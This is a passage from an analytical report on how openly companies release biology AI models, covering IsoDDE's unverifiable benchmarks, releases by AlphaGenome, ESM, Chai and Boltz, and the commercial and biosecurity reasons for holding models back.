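| The same, high accuracy only | 334 new complexes | 39% | 17% (AlphaFold 3), 2% (Boltz-2) |
| An antibody's most variable loop | 334 new complexes | 70% within 2 ångströms | 58% (AlphaFold 3), 43% (Boltz-2) |
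| Binding strength (correlation) | FEP+ 4 | 0.85 | 0.78 (physical simulation) |
| Binding strength (correlation) | OpenFE | 0.73 | 0.72 (physical simulation) |
| Binding strength (correlation) | CASP16 | 0.75 | 0.65 (next best method) |
| Finding binding pockets (0 to 1) | Recent structures | 0.75 | 0.51 (P2Rank) |
| Finding hidden pockets (0 to 1) | Part of the same set | 0.17 | 0.10 (P2Rank) |

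Isomorphic Labs' claim to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy is based on the top row, which covers the least familiar Runs N' Poses complexes. AlphaFold 3 and the models built on its design had all done badly on these. The lead is smaller on more familiar complexes, and it is 11 percentage points on FoldBench.

For antibodies, a prediction counted as highly accurate if it scored above 0.8 on DockQ, which compares the predicted contact surface between two proteins with the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. IsoDDE reached this level for 59% of complexes when the company ran it from 1,000 random starts for each one.

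AlphaFold 3 does not predict binding strength, which chemists use to choose which compounds to make. The most trusted way to compute it has been free energy perturbation (FEP), a physical simulation that needs an experimental structure, expert preparation and many hours of processor time for each prediction. IsoDDE needs no experimental structure, and Isomorphic said it could surpass FEP. It scored higher than FEP on the FEP+ 4 benchmark, but the two were effectively tied on OpenFE (0.73 against 0.72).

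IsoDDE finds pockets from a protein's sequence alone, marking the amino acids where some ligand might bind. It did this much better than P2Rank, a widely used open program, but both did poorly on pockets that open only when a ligand is present. Isomorphic's showcase was cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins. For about 15 years researchers knew of one main binding site on cereblon, and a study published in 2026 found another, hidden one. IsoDDE located both from the sequence and then placed a ligand in each with errors of 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms. The result is impressive, but the company chose this example after the answer was known.

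### What Isomorphic kept back

Isomorphic's release was the thinnest in the AlphaFold line since DeepMind's preview of AlphaFold 3 in October 2023:

| Part | In the February 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Method description | Almost nothing on the network's design or training |
| Input pipeline | Missing |
| Inference code | Missing |
| Weights | Missing |
| Training code | Missing |
| Training data | A cut-off date, but no account of what the data contained |
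| Outputs | Scores and selected examples; no web server |

The public deposit of Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) is a single PDF. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit, but this is of little practical use because the deposit includes no program or data.

DeepMind's 2023 preview did not explain its method either, but DeepMind followed it with a full paper. Isomorphic has no plans to reveal how IsoDDE works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, which reprinted *Nature*'s news story. Max Jaderberg, the company's president, said only that its models were "profoundly different" from others and that the gains came from a combination of computing, data and algorithms. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning,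 told Endpoints News that there were many small improvements and some big changes to the architecture. It is unclear which models make up the engine.

Isomorphic announced its results on its own website instead of in a journal, roughly as Wankowicz and colleagues had urged in their 2024 letter. No journal had to make an exception to its rules, and the report was clearly not a peer-reviewed paper. But the company also asked readers to cite it, and researchers do, because its scores are now the ones other methods try to exceed.

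### Checking a company's own scores

When a company reports results on a public benchmark, outsiders can look up the test cases and the definition of success, and judge whether the test is hard. Approved academics can also run AlphaFold 3 on the same cases to check the score that IsoDDE is compared with.

*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* reports that AlphaFold 3 got 26 of the 90 least familiar ligands right (28.9%), whereas Isomorphic's figure for AlphaFold 3, 23.3%, would be 21 of 90. If both teams used the same ligands, the difference could come from the alignments, the random starts or the way each team counted successes. IsoDDE's 50% is about 1.7 times the higher figure and more than double the lower one. Even the smaller lead is too large to be luck on 90 cases.

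Nobody outside Isomorphic can do the same for IsoDDE's half of the comparison. Unlike the AlphaFold 3 paper, Isomorphic's deposit did not include predicted structures, so readers have to accept the 50% figure as given.

Even a correct score may mean less than it seems if the training and test data overlapped. Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, told Endpoints News that such overlap happens very easily with models that predict binding strength. He found the results hard to judge because Isomorphic had not described how it separated the training data from the test data. The company did report that its accuracy held up for compounds with low, medium and high chemical similarity, which is evidence against simple memorisation. But outsiders cannot repeat that analysis without the training data.

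The stated cut-off date is only a partial safeguard against overlap between training and test data. Schaarschmidt said that the company uses public data, synthetic data and data that it will try to license. Synthetic data can carry information from after the cut-off if the model that generated it was trained on later structures. Measurements of binding strength are a further problem because they are kept in separate databases that keep growing. In *STORM*, Pandit, Koodli and colleagues at Stanford (2026) encountered this problem with another model, AQAffinity, whose developers had published everything. They excluded it from their comparison because its training data overlapped with the benchmarks. They also excluded IsoDDE, because a higher score might simply reflect different data.

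STORM consists of 15 small neural networks trained on 1.7 million published measurements of binding strength, with no information about three-dimensional shape. It roughly matched Boltz-2, which first predicts the structure of the whole complex, on FEP+ 4, OpenFE and CASP16, the three benchmarks on which Isomorphic reported its binding scores. A model can evidently do well on these tests by learning how similar compounds behaved. IsoDDE scored higher than both, but the scores alone don't show whether Isomorphic has a better method or better measurements to train on.

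The choice of settings is also unknown. IsoDDE's success rate on antibodies rose by 20 points with more random starts, so a fair comparison has to give every model the same number of starts. Physical simulations also depend heavily on how carefully they are prepared. Ramy Farid, whose company Schrödinger sells such software, told Endpoints News that Isomorphic had not adequately explained how it reported those results, and that readers could easily draw wrong conclusions. Farid has a commercial interest, but on OpenFE slightly better preparation would be enough to reverse the ranking.

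Finally, outsiders see only the results that Isomorphic selected, and they do not know how many versions of IsoDDE it tried on these benchmarks before choosing one to report. Picking the version that scores best on a public test inflates the score a little, even if no test case was in the training data. Jaderberg said that the company has other versions, some of them for its partners, which use different data sources. The published scores may therefore not apply to the version that Lilly or Novartis benefits from.

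### Impressed scientists and an open rival

Most of the scientists who commented believed the results. Mohammed AlQuraishi was especially struck by the accuracy on unfamiliar ligands, which he called "the really hard problem", and inferred that Isomorphic must have done something quite new. James Fraser, who co-wrote the 2024 letter, told Endpoints News that the performance seemed far beyond that of other groups. He expected the field to need time, and probably some hints about Isomorphic's method, to catch up.

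They disagreed about the role of private data. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that the report followed extensive efforts by Isomorphic to gain access to drug companies' unpublished structures, so nobody could say how much the structures had contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now runs the company Boltz, doubted that they were essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. The answer matters a good deal to academics, who could eventually work out a better algorithm themselves but can't do the same for a company's private crystal structures.

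Jaderberg hoped that the report would "galvanize" other teams, and a published score can do that by showing that a level of accuracy is within reach. Five months later, the OpenDDE project at Aureka AI Research released a model under the Apache 2.0 licence, with its training code and weights. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that the model reached IsoDDE's level of accuracy. On antibodies it came close, scoring 70.0% on FoldBench against Isomorphic's reported 75.6%, though the team's own chart still shows a gap. On the least familiar ligands it scored 15.6%, and Isomorphic kept its lead.

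The OpenDDE team also assembled 164 antibody complexes from newly released structures and ran several open models on them. OpenDDE predicted 66.4% correctly, and the next best model predicted 51.0%. IsoDDE is missing from that comparison because only Isomorphic can run it.

### CASP17

A blind test would have removed most of these doubts. Isomorphic could have taken one without revealing its method, since CASP does not ask entrants for code.

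The seventeenth CASP, held in the summer of 2026, had 269 registered groups (CASP, 2026). The organisers focused on problems that deep learning had not yet solved, and two of their categories match IsoDDE's main claims. CASP (2026) listed complexes of antibodies and other immune proteins with their targets as a major area of failure for current methods. It also sought sets of ligand complexes from drug design, because predictions in the 2024 contest had often been less accurate than experiments, especially for proteins with few known relatives. The ligand assessor came from the University of Basel, where researchers had built Runs N' Poses.

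The results came out around the conference in Rome, which opened on 30 November. 毛 and 杨 report that the team from Nankai and Tianjin took first place for immune complexes, both in the opening stage and in the combined ranking. They do not mention Isomorphic Labs, and Isomorphic's funding announcement, published two weeks before the conference, does not mention the contest. So there is no sign that IsoDDE took part, and no way to tell whether it would have beaten the Nankai team.

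The absence is a little odd, because DeepMind has kept ties to CASP. In July 2025 it agreed to a one-time gift that would support the contest for about a year, according to a report by the news site STAT quoted by a forum user, boboviz (2025).

New structures for testing such models also appear outside CASP. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes 717 structures of proteins with bound ligands that the OpenBind project released in August 2026. Anyone can test Boltz-2 or Protenix on them, but testing IsoDDE would again require Isomorphic to run the model and report the score.

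### Drugs as evidence

A drug that works could answer doubts about Isomorphic's benchmarks. Hassabis once gave the end of 2025 as the date for the first clinical trials. He later told Endpoints News that he had misspoken and meant the choice of a first candidate for preclinical work. Early in 2026 he expected trials to begin by the end of that year. In November the company reported positive preclinical results in its cancer and immunology programmes and with its partners, "setting the stage for clinical entry". It published no data and did not name a first candidate or a starting date for trials.

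Early trials mainly test whether a compound is safe and at what dose, so even if they began promptly, they would provide little evidence about IsoDDE for some years. A successful drug would be better evidence, but its success would also depend on the choice of target, the skill of the chemists and many laboratory tests. Isomorphic could show much more about the engine's accuracy by publishing experimental structures of its own compounds next to predictions it had made beforehand.

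The partnerships are indirect evidence. Drug companies can compare predictions with their own unpublished structures, and Novartis was presumably satisfied with the results when it expanded its deal. But that expansion came a year before the IsoDDE announcement, and the partners' findings remain confidential.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

The *Financial Times* broke the news in late July 2026 that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic. Other members had moved elsewhere, some to Isomorphic Labs. The headline of *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) linked the decision to Google's focus on Gemini,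 its general-purpose AI model. The database of predicted structures and the AlphaFold 3 server stay online.

John Moult was not surprised. He thought DeepMind had chosen protein structure because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, and show others, and that after succeeding it looked for another mission. He added that many related problems remain unsolved, such as how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. Isomorphic Labs reports its largest gains on these problems, and some of the people who built AlphaFold now work on them there.

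## Other companies' biology models: ESM3, AlphaGenome, Chai and Boltz

Partial release is common among companies that build biology models. EvolutionaryScale let scientists download its smaller models and Chai Discovery let them download its first, but both start-ups kept stronger models for paying customers or selected partners. DeepMind released more of AlphaGenome, its model of DNA, than of AlphaFold 3. The fullest releases came from a university group, which later founded the company Boltz, and from a non-profit.

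### ESM: Meta, a start-up, then a non-profit

The ESM models, which began with a research team at Meta, are language models for proteins. They are trained to predict hidden amino acids in a sequence from the rest. To do this well across millions of sequences, the network has to learn which positions depend on each other, which is much of what AlphaFold 2 gets from an alignment.

ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, uses a protein language model to predict a protein's structure from its sequence. It needs no alignment, so it doesn't use the 2.2 terabytes of databases that AlphaFold 2 searches. It is faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. Meta released the code and weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

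Meta then disbanded the team, and former members founded EvolutionaryScale in 2023, according to the company directory Startup Intros. The start-up launched publicly in June 2024 with $142 million in seed funding. Its chief scientist, Alexander Rives, told Fortune (2024) that the sum reflected the "great deal of compute" that such models need.

EvolutionaryScale's first product, ESM3, handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together, and users can prompt it with any combination of the three. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 2.78 billion natural proteins. To demonstrate the model, EvolutionaryScale presented a new fluorescent protein so different from known ones that natural evolution might have needed more than 500 million years to produce it.

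The company gave a limited group of users access to a test version of an API, an online interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. It offered only the smallest ESM3 model for download, with 1.4 billion parameters, one-seventieth the size of the largest. Scientists could study the design on their own computers but could not run the largest model there. *Science* still published the ESM3 paper in January 2025, so *Nature* was not the only journal to accept a paper whose strongest model could not be downloaded.

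According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the small model's licence ruled out commercial activity and drug development, and forbade using the model to train similar ones even for non-commercial purposes. Five months later, DeepMind put a similar ban on training into its terms for AlphaFold 3.

EvolutionaryScale later loosened these terms. By December 2025, its Cambrian Open License Agreement covered the small ESM3 and a newer language model, ESMC 6B. In July 2026, the company's website listed the small ESM3 under the MIT licence and offered all three sizes through the API. However, a mirror of the model's download page, by then under the name of Biohub, still showed a non-commercial licence in May 2026.

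Biohub is a non-profit medical research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The EvolutionaryScale team joined it in November 2025, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025), a notice from the start-up's law firm. Rives became Biohub's head of science.

Six months later, on 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) made three things freely available:

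- ESMC, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences
- ESMFold2, which predicts the structures of complexes and can design proteins that bind to a chosen target
- ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures

The announcement does not name a licence, but Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes the models as open source. Other developers soon ran ESMFold2 on the least familiar ligands in Runs N' Poses, and it scored about as well as AlphaFold 3.

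### AlphaGenome: the model came with the journal paper

Only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Much of the rest controls when and where genes are active, and many mutations linked to disease lie there. AlphaGenome takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of properties, such as how much RNA a gene produces in a given tissue. To estimate a mutation's effect, it compares its predictions with and without the mutation.

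DeepMind announced AlphaGenome on 25 June 2025 with a preprint and a free API for non-commercial research. Avsec and Latysheva (2025) wrote in *AlphaGenome* that DeepMind planned to release the model itself. DeepMind released it on 28 January 2026, the day *Nature* published the paper.

| | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| First description | Results only, October 2023 | Preprint, June 2025 |
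| First public access | Web server with a fixed list of ligands, ten predictions a day | API that accepts users' own DNA sequences, suited to thousands of predictions |
| Journal paper | May 2024 | January 2026 |
| Inference code and weights | Six months after the paper | With the paper |
| Who can get the weights | Approved non-commercial users, in two or three days | Non-commercial users who accept the terms, immediately |
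| Passing on the weights | Only within the user's organisation | To other non-commercial users, on the same terms |
| Training data | A list of public sources | The processed data, except one source |

DeepMind reversed the order it had followed with AlphaFold 3 by letting scientists test AlphaGenome on their own DNA sequences for seven months before the paper appeared. Readers could download the model as soon as the paper was published. The same approach with AlphaFold 3 would have met the main complaints in the 2024 open letter about it.

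The data release also went further than anything DeepMind had done for AlphaFold. Google DeepMind provides the full training, validation and test sets on AlphaGenome's download page, except for GTEx, a collection of measurements from human tissues whose licence did not allow DeepMind to redistribute it.

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that DeepMind trained some versions of the model on three-quarters of the genome and tested them on stretches from the remaining quarter. Those versions beat the best outside model on 22 of 24 such tests. Outsiders can see exactly which stretches DeepMind kept out of training, but they still lack the version of AlphaFold 3 that DeepMind used in that model's best-known test.

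DeepMind lists no training code among the released parts, so a group that wants to retrain AlphaGenome has to write its own. But some universities have enough computing power to do the training. Avsec and Latysheva say that training a single model, before the final step that combines several into one, took four hours on Google's chips and half as much computation as its predecessor, Enformer.

AlphaGenome's commercial restrictions are much the same as AlphaFold 3's. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* limit the weights and predictions to non-commercial organisations. Scientists may adapt the model to their own data, but the same terms apply to the adapted version and to any model trained on AlphaGenome's predictions to perform similarly.

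In September 2026 DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of the predicted effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) describes a website that requires no coding skills. The Atlas is free only for non-commercial use, whereas drug companies could use the AlphaFold database free of charge from its first day.

In *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions*, Kahn (2026) reports that DeepMind will sell commercial licences through Google Cloud "soon", and that Isomorphic Labs will also need one. By contrast, Isomorphic's competitors cannot buy access to AlphaFold 3's weights. Pushmeet Kohli, who in 2024 defended the limits on AlphaFold 3 by pointing to Isomorphic's business, is now also chief scientist of Google Cloud.

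DeepMind gave several scientists early access to the Atlas, and one group confirmed a prediction in the laboratory. The model had flagged a mutation in a patient with a severe form of epilepsy and predicted that it lengthened a brain protein by 13 amino acids. This is one success from testers DeepMind chose, but any academic can now look for failures.

### Chai Discovery: one open model, then a product

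Chai Discovery, founded in San Francisco in March 2024, published its first model, Chai-1, that September. Chai-1's code and weights are now free for commercial use. The company has kept its later models closed.

On 30 June 2025, Chai announced Chai-2, which designs antibodies and other proteins that bind to a chosen target. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Boitreaud, Dent and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test. The team selected 52 target proteins from suppliers' catalogues, leaving out any that closely resembled a protein with a known antibody structure. For each target, the program received the protein and up to four amino acids marking where the antibody should attach. The team made up to 20 designs per target in each of two antibody formats and tested whether they bound.

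Of 701 designs, 109 (15.5%) succeeded, and 26 of the 52 targets had at least one success. According to the team, earlier methods of designing antibodies from scratch rarely had success rates above 0.1%. For miniproteins, which are smaller and simpler, the rate was 68% on five targets that other groups had also tried.

A laboratory test is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because the answer is not in any database, although the 15.5% figure covers only binding, and an antibody that binds is not necessarily a usable drug. Boitreaud and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet confirmed that the antibodies attach at the intended place. They compared Chai-2's structure predictions with those of AlphaFold 2.3 because AlphaFold 3's terms bar commercial use, so readers cannot tell how Chai-2 stood against the strongest model DeepMind had released.

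The Chai-2 report gives the number of hits for many of the targets and describes the measurements well enough for another laboratory to follow. But repeating them requires the designs' amino acid sequences, and the report's tables identify the designs only by labels such as "LIF design 1". Testing Chai-2 on a new target requires the model, which Chai Discovery at first offered only to "select partners".

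According to Chai Discovery, an agreement with Eli Lilly in June 2026 gave selected biotechnology firms a free trial of Chai's miniprotein tools, but they need a licence for any further preclinical testing. The offer doesn't include antibodies and isn't open to academics.

Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the drug company GSK independently tested Chai's claims before signing a deal in October 2026. Christopher Austin, a senior research executive at GSK, found the Chai-2 paper impressive but did not believe it. GSK chose the targets, Chai sent only the sequences of its designs, and GSK made and tested the proteins in its own laboratories. For every target, GSK found designs that bound.

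This test was blind in much the same sense as CASP, and it supports Chai's claims better than the company's own report can. But GSK ran it to choose a supplier, and the article does not give the number of targets or the hit rate. Other scientists therefore learn only that the results satisfied GSK, which had been sceptical.

Chai discloses even less about its next model, Chai-3. Chai had not revealed the model's existence before licensing its platform to Pfizer in June 2026, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Pfizer Licenses Chai Discovery’s AI Platform for Drug Research*. Chai says that Chai-3 doubles its predecessor's success rate. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Chai Discovery Enters License Agreement with Pfizer to Accelerate Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that Pfizer also gets a custom model built on its own data.

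These licences are Chai's whole business, as it develops no drugs of its own. It signed six drug companies in nine months, including Eli Lilly and Novartis, which also work with Isomorphic Labs. In July 2026 it raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Chai Discovery raises $400M as AI drug discovery booms*). If both companies' methods became public, Isomorphic could still earn money from drugs, but Chai would have little left to sell.

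### Boltz: open models first, a company afterwards

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 and released both under the permissive MIT licence. In October 2025, researchers linked to that team released BoltzGen, which designs proteins to bind a target, under the same licence.

Early in 2026, Gabriele Corso and two other developers launched Boltz as a public benefit company, a type of American company that commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. It offers a hosted design service, Boltz Lab, and works with drug companies, including Pfizer. Anyone can download and run Boltz-2 for free, so the company presumably has to earn money from convenience, computing power and models adapted to a client's needs.

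Boltz-1, Boltz-2 and BoltzGen all date from before the launch, so they are weak evidence of what Boltz will do with a model its investors have paid for. Chai also began with an open model. One difference is that Corso doubts private data are essential to better predictions. A company that trains on public structures has no clients' secrets to protect, which removes one obstacle to releasing the weights, but the commercial obstacle remains.

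### When a company opens a model

Biohub says it made this choice because it believes open science speeds up discovery. The other companies say little about why they release some models and withhold others, so readers have to infer their reasons from what they did.

A developer's source of income seems to matter most to how openly it releases its models. The ESM team is the nearest thing to an experiment, because Rives led its science at both EvolutionaryScale and Biohub. The team's work was open at Meta, which did not depend on selling protein models. At EvolutionaryScale, a start-up with investors to repay and an API to sell, the team kept the larger versions of ESM3 behind the API. Within about six months of joining Biohub, a non-profit, it was giving away its new models. The release terms changed each time the funding did, though other things, including the competition, also changed over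 those years.

DeepMind's two releases fit the same pattern. AlphaFold 3 predicts how drugs bind, which is the business of DeepMind's sister company. AlphaGenome helps explain what mutations do, which is useful to drug companies but further from designing a molecule, and DeepMind opened it sooner and on easier terms.

Size matters partly because larger models cost more to train. EvolutionaryScale released the version of ESM3 that was cheapest to train and kept the one that had used most of the computing. AlphaGenome's low training cost may also have made it easier to release, since a competitor with similar data could build its own fairly soon. But size alone doesn't keep a model closed, since Biohub released ESMC, which was trained on as many proteins as the largest ESM3.

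Companies also relax their terms as a model ages. The small ESM3 and Chai-1 both started with non-commercial licences and later got permissive ones, as AlphaFold 2's weights had in 2022. A non-commercial licence is therefore less of a barrier than it first appears, though a later change doesn't help a start-up that needs the model now.

Open rivals probably lead companies to lift restrictions on their own models sooner. Once companies could use Boltz-1 free of charge, Chai had little to gain from restricting Chai-1, which was about as accurate. Open rivals have not yet had that effect in protein design. Biohub reports that 15% to 29% of ESMFold2's antibody-type designs bound to their targets, compared with 15.5% for Chai-2, but the targets were different. Biohub's included proteins such as PD-L1 that already have approved antibody drugs, while Chai deliberately avoided proteins with known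 antibodies. GSK signed with Chai more than four months after ESMFold2 became publicly available to download.

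## The releases compared, and the reasons for holding back

AlphaFold 2 was the most open of DeepMind's releases, so they did not become steadily more closed. From January 2022, companies could do more with it than with RoseTTAFold, the university program that came out shortly before it. In the table, code counts as usable if a biologist can run it on a protein she chooses.

| Release | From first public result to usable code | Input pipeline | Inference code | Weights | Training code | Commercial use |
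|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold at CASP13 | Never; code for the contest proteins after 13 months | No | In part | Yes | No | Code only |
| AlphaFold 2 | 7½ months | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Code at once, weights six months later |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | None yet, six months after the preview | No | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | 12 months after the preview, six after the paper | Yes | Yes | Approved non-commercial users | No | None at first; code only by June 2026 |
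| IsoDDE | None after almost ten months | No | No | No | No | Isomorphic Labs and its partners |
| RoseTTAFold | A month at most | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Code free, weights for a fee |

DeepMind blamed its internal infrastructure for a gap in the CASP13 release and cited commercial interests for the limits on AlphaFold 3. *Nature*'s editor mentioned biosecurity. What a company withholds, and from whom, would depend on which of these reasons it was acting on, so the table helps to judge them.

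### Internal infrastructure

DeepMind gave this reason for leaving out the input pipeline of its CASP13 system. In the README that Charmve copied, it also mentioned "external tools which we cannot open source". If these were serious obstacles, outsiders should have struggled to rebuild the pipeline, and DeepMind should have faced the same obstacles with its next system.

One outside programmer rebuilt the code that generates the networks' inputs, using public tools. This was possible because, according to the README, every input the networks needed came from the sequence itself, an alignment made with the public program HHblits, or a statistical model fitted to that alignment. DeepMind used other outside programs only for inputs it marked as unnecessary for running the networks. The external tools were therefore a real obstacle only if DeepMind had fitted the statistical model with someone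 else's private software.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 with a much heavier pipeline eighteen months later. The obstacle in 2020 was probably the work of separating the code from Google's computers, which DeepMind had little reason to do for a system it was already replacing. DeepMind wrote in one passage of the README that it was "unable" to release the code, and in another that there was "currently no plan" to do so. The second wording seems more accurate. Many academics leave their code unpublished for the same reason.

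Infrastructure may better explain the missing training code, since DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on Google's own chips with software written for them. But training code is also commercially valuable, because a drug company can use it to adapt the model to its private structures. The table is consistent with both explanations. RoseTTAFold's developers also left out their training code, though they had no parent company to protect, so the omission alone is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

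### Commercial interest

Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind said in 2024 that the company had to balance scientists' access to AlphaFold 3 against Isomorphic Labs' drug discovery business. A company with that motive would withhold whatever its competitors could use to design drugs. It would be more generous to academics who did not pass the model on, and would relax its terms once competitors had a model just as good.

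The releases in the table fit a commercial motive well. The AlphaFold 3 server did not accept new compounds, which are the ones that matter to a drug company, and DeepMind later gave the weights only to non-commercial users. Isomorphic Labs then released no part of IsoDDE, the system closest to its own products.

DeepMind opened AlphaFold 2's weights to companies in January 2022, when Isomorphic Labs already existed, but this is consistent with a commercial motive because Isomorphic gave up little. AlphaFold 2 does not predict how drugs bind, RoseTTAFold was available, and the OpenFold group was already building a free copy. The commercial motive does not explain why DeepMind refused to show AlphaFold 3's code to three reviewers, who work in confidence. DeepMind may have disliked handing unreleased software to scientists who develop rival methods.

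Companies publish research that competitors can read for free partly because it helps them recruit scientists. Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that individual biologists had received and found that employers who let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries. Scientists value publication enough to give up pay for it. Diana Hicks (1995) argued that companies also publish to show outsiders their expertise, which brings them into contact with academic researchers and their unpublished knowledge.

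How much a company loses by publishing depends on who uses the results. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied about 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited scientific papers. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. Arora, Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi (2018) found that publications by scientists at large companies declined in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006.

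This describes DeepMind's position fairly well. Until 2021 it had no drug business that a competitor could damage, and publishing AlphaFold brought it reputation, recruits, and eventually a Nobel Prize. Once Isomorphic Labs existed, the same research contributed to both Alphabet's own products and those of its rivals. On the economists' account, Alphabet then had more reason both to do this research and to keep it private. Their evidence is limited here, because Arora and his colleagues count publications and do not measure how much of a method each one discloses. DeepMind has also continued to publish papers in biology, including the one on AlphaGenome.

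A company can get some of the benefits of publishing without a journal. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who co-signed the 2024 letter to *Nature*, told a workshop that many developers of biological AI tools "don't care about publications" (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). They post their models and results on their own websites. Isomorphic Labs posted its results this way, but not its model.

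### Biosecurity

*Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, named biosecurity among the factors the journal considers when authors do not share code. DeepMind had published its own assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, on the day the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared. In it, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) wrote that the model "can be safely released" and would not materially increase risk compared with other structure predictors already publicly available.

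They gave two main reasons. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules the user already has in mind and does not design new ones, and the Protein Data Bank already contains public structures from many viruses and other pathogens. DeepMind consulted outside experts in fields from virology to national security, and an internal safety council had reviewed the assessment. The consultations took place throughout AlphaFold's development, so not all of them concerned the third version. Readers have only DeepMind's summary of the experts' views. "Released" could also mean the web server alone, which was all DeepMind offered that day, but the comparison with other predictors is about what the model can do.

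If biosecurity had shaped the release, the limits should have applied to dangerous proteins and unknown users, but only a few did. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)*, a submission to the US standards agency, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) from the Rosetta community note that the server blocked a small number of viral proteins. Griffin and colleagues described this screening as a trial for more powerful future models. Scientists protested against other limits, on new drug compounds and the number of predictions a day. The later terms for the weights fit a biosecurity rationale even less well, since they allow a news organisation to apply but not a vaccine manufacturer.

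Some of those terms would suit a biosecurity policy. Google vets applicants and marks each copy of the weights. Specialists call this managed access, where the developer controls who can use a model and how. A company might use it out of concern about misuse or about competitors.

DeepMind did cite safety when it withheld the weights of another model, AlphaMissense, in 2023, saying it wanted to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". According to Undark, DeepMind's responsible AI team and an outside biosafety expert had assessed the decision. Curtis and colleagues report that some researchers doubted that safety was the only reason and feared that companies would use biosecurity as a "pretext" for protecting their business.

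Curtis and colleagues also surveyed the Rosetta community, mostly at a conference in Denmark. The 54 people who answered were divided on whether safety concerns ever justify restricting protein design tools. Most of the 51 who answered a further question did not find the existing justifications credible. The sample is small and consists of people whose work depends on access to such tools, so it is better evidence that they mistrust the justifications than that the justifications were given in bad faith. Curtis and colleagues also treat DeepMind's quick promise to release AlphaFold 3's weights as a reason to question its original justification. But that justification was commercial, and Skipper's remark had probably confused the matter.

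### What experts fear from open biology models

In March 2024, protein designers published values and voluntary commitments on the use of AI in their field. They listed openness among the values and committed to buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The reasoning is that a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the molecule, so the DNA order is a good place to check.

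Other experts thought this was too little. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), by Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom had signed the commitments as supporters, argues that scientists do not rely on voluntary promises to protect human subjects or to handle live Ebola virus safely. Model developers are under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity, and have no standard way to evaluate the risk. Curtis and colleagues confirm the last point. They knew of several teams that had assessed their own models, but they knew of no common method and nobody who had decided beforehand what result would stop a release.

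Speakers at the National Academies workshop in 2025 differed mainly on where to start. Gitter wanted openness by default, with controlled access only for a very specific need, and thought developers should consider the risks long before they have a model to release. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, preferred tiers, with low-risk tools left open and stricter conditions as risk increases. She also said that most computational tools in biology do not pose high risks. Most models, including a structure predictor like AlphaFold 2, would be treated much the same under either approach.

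Deciding which tier a model belongs in is harder. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that when experts reviewed a sensitive paper he had worked on, their opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the team kept removing material until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making the dangerous thing.

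Precautions can also harm useful research. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences, among others, from the training data of the ESM3 model that it let scientists download. Its co-founder Nick Sofroniew told the workshop that this made the model worse at some tasks that matter to vaccine researchers. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, argues that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk because these tools also matter for vaccines, agriculture and medicine.

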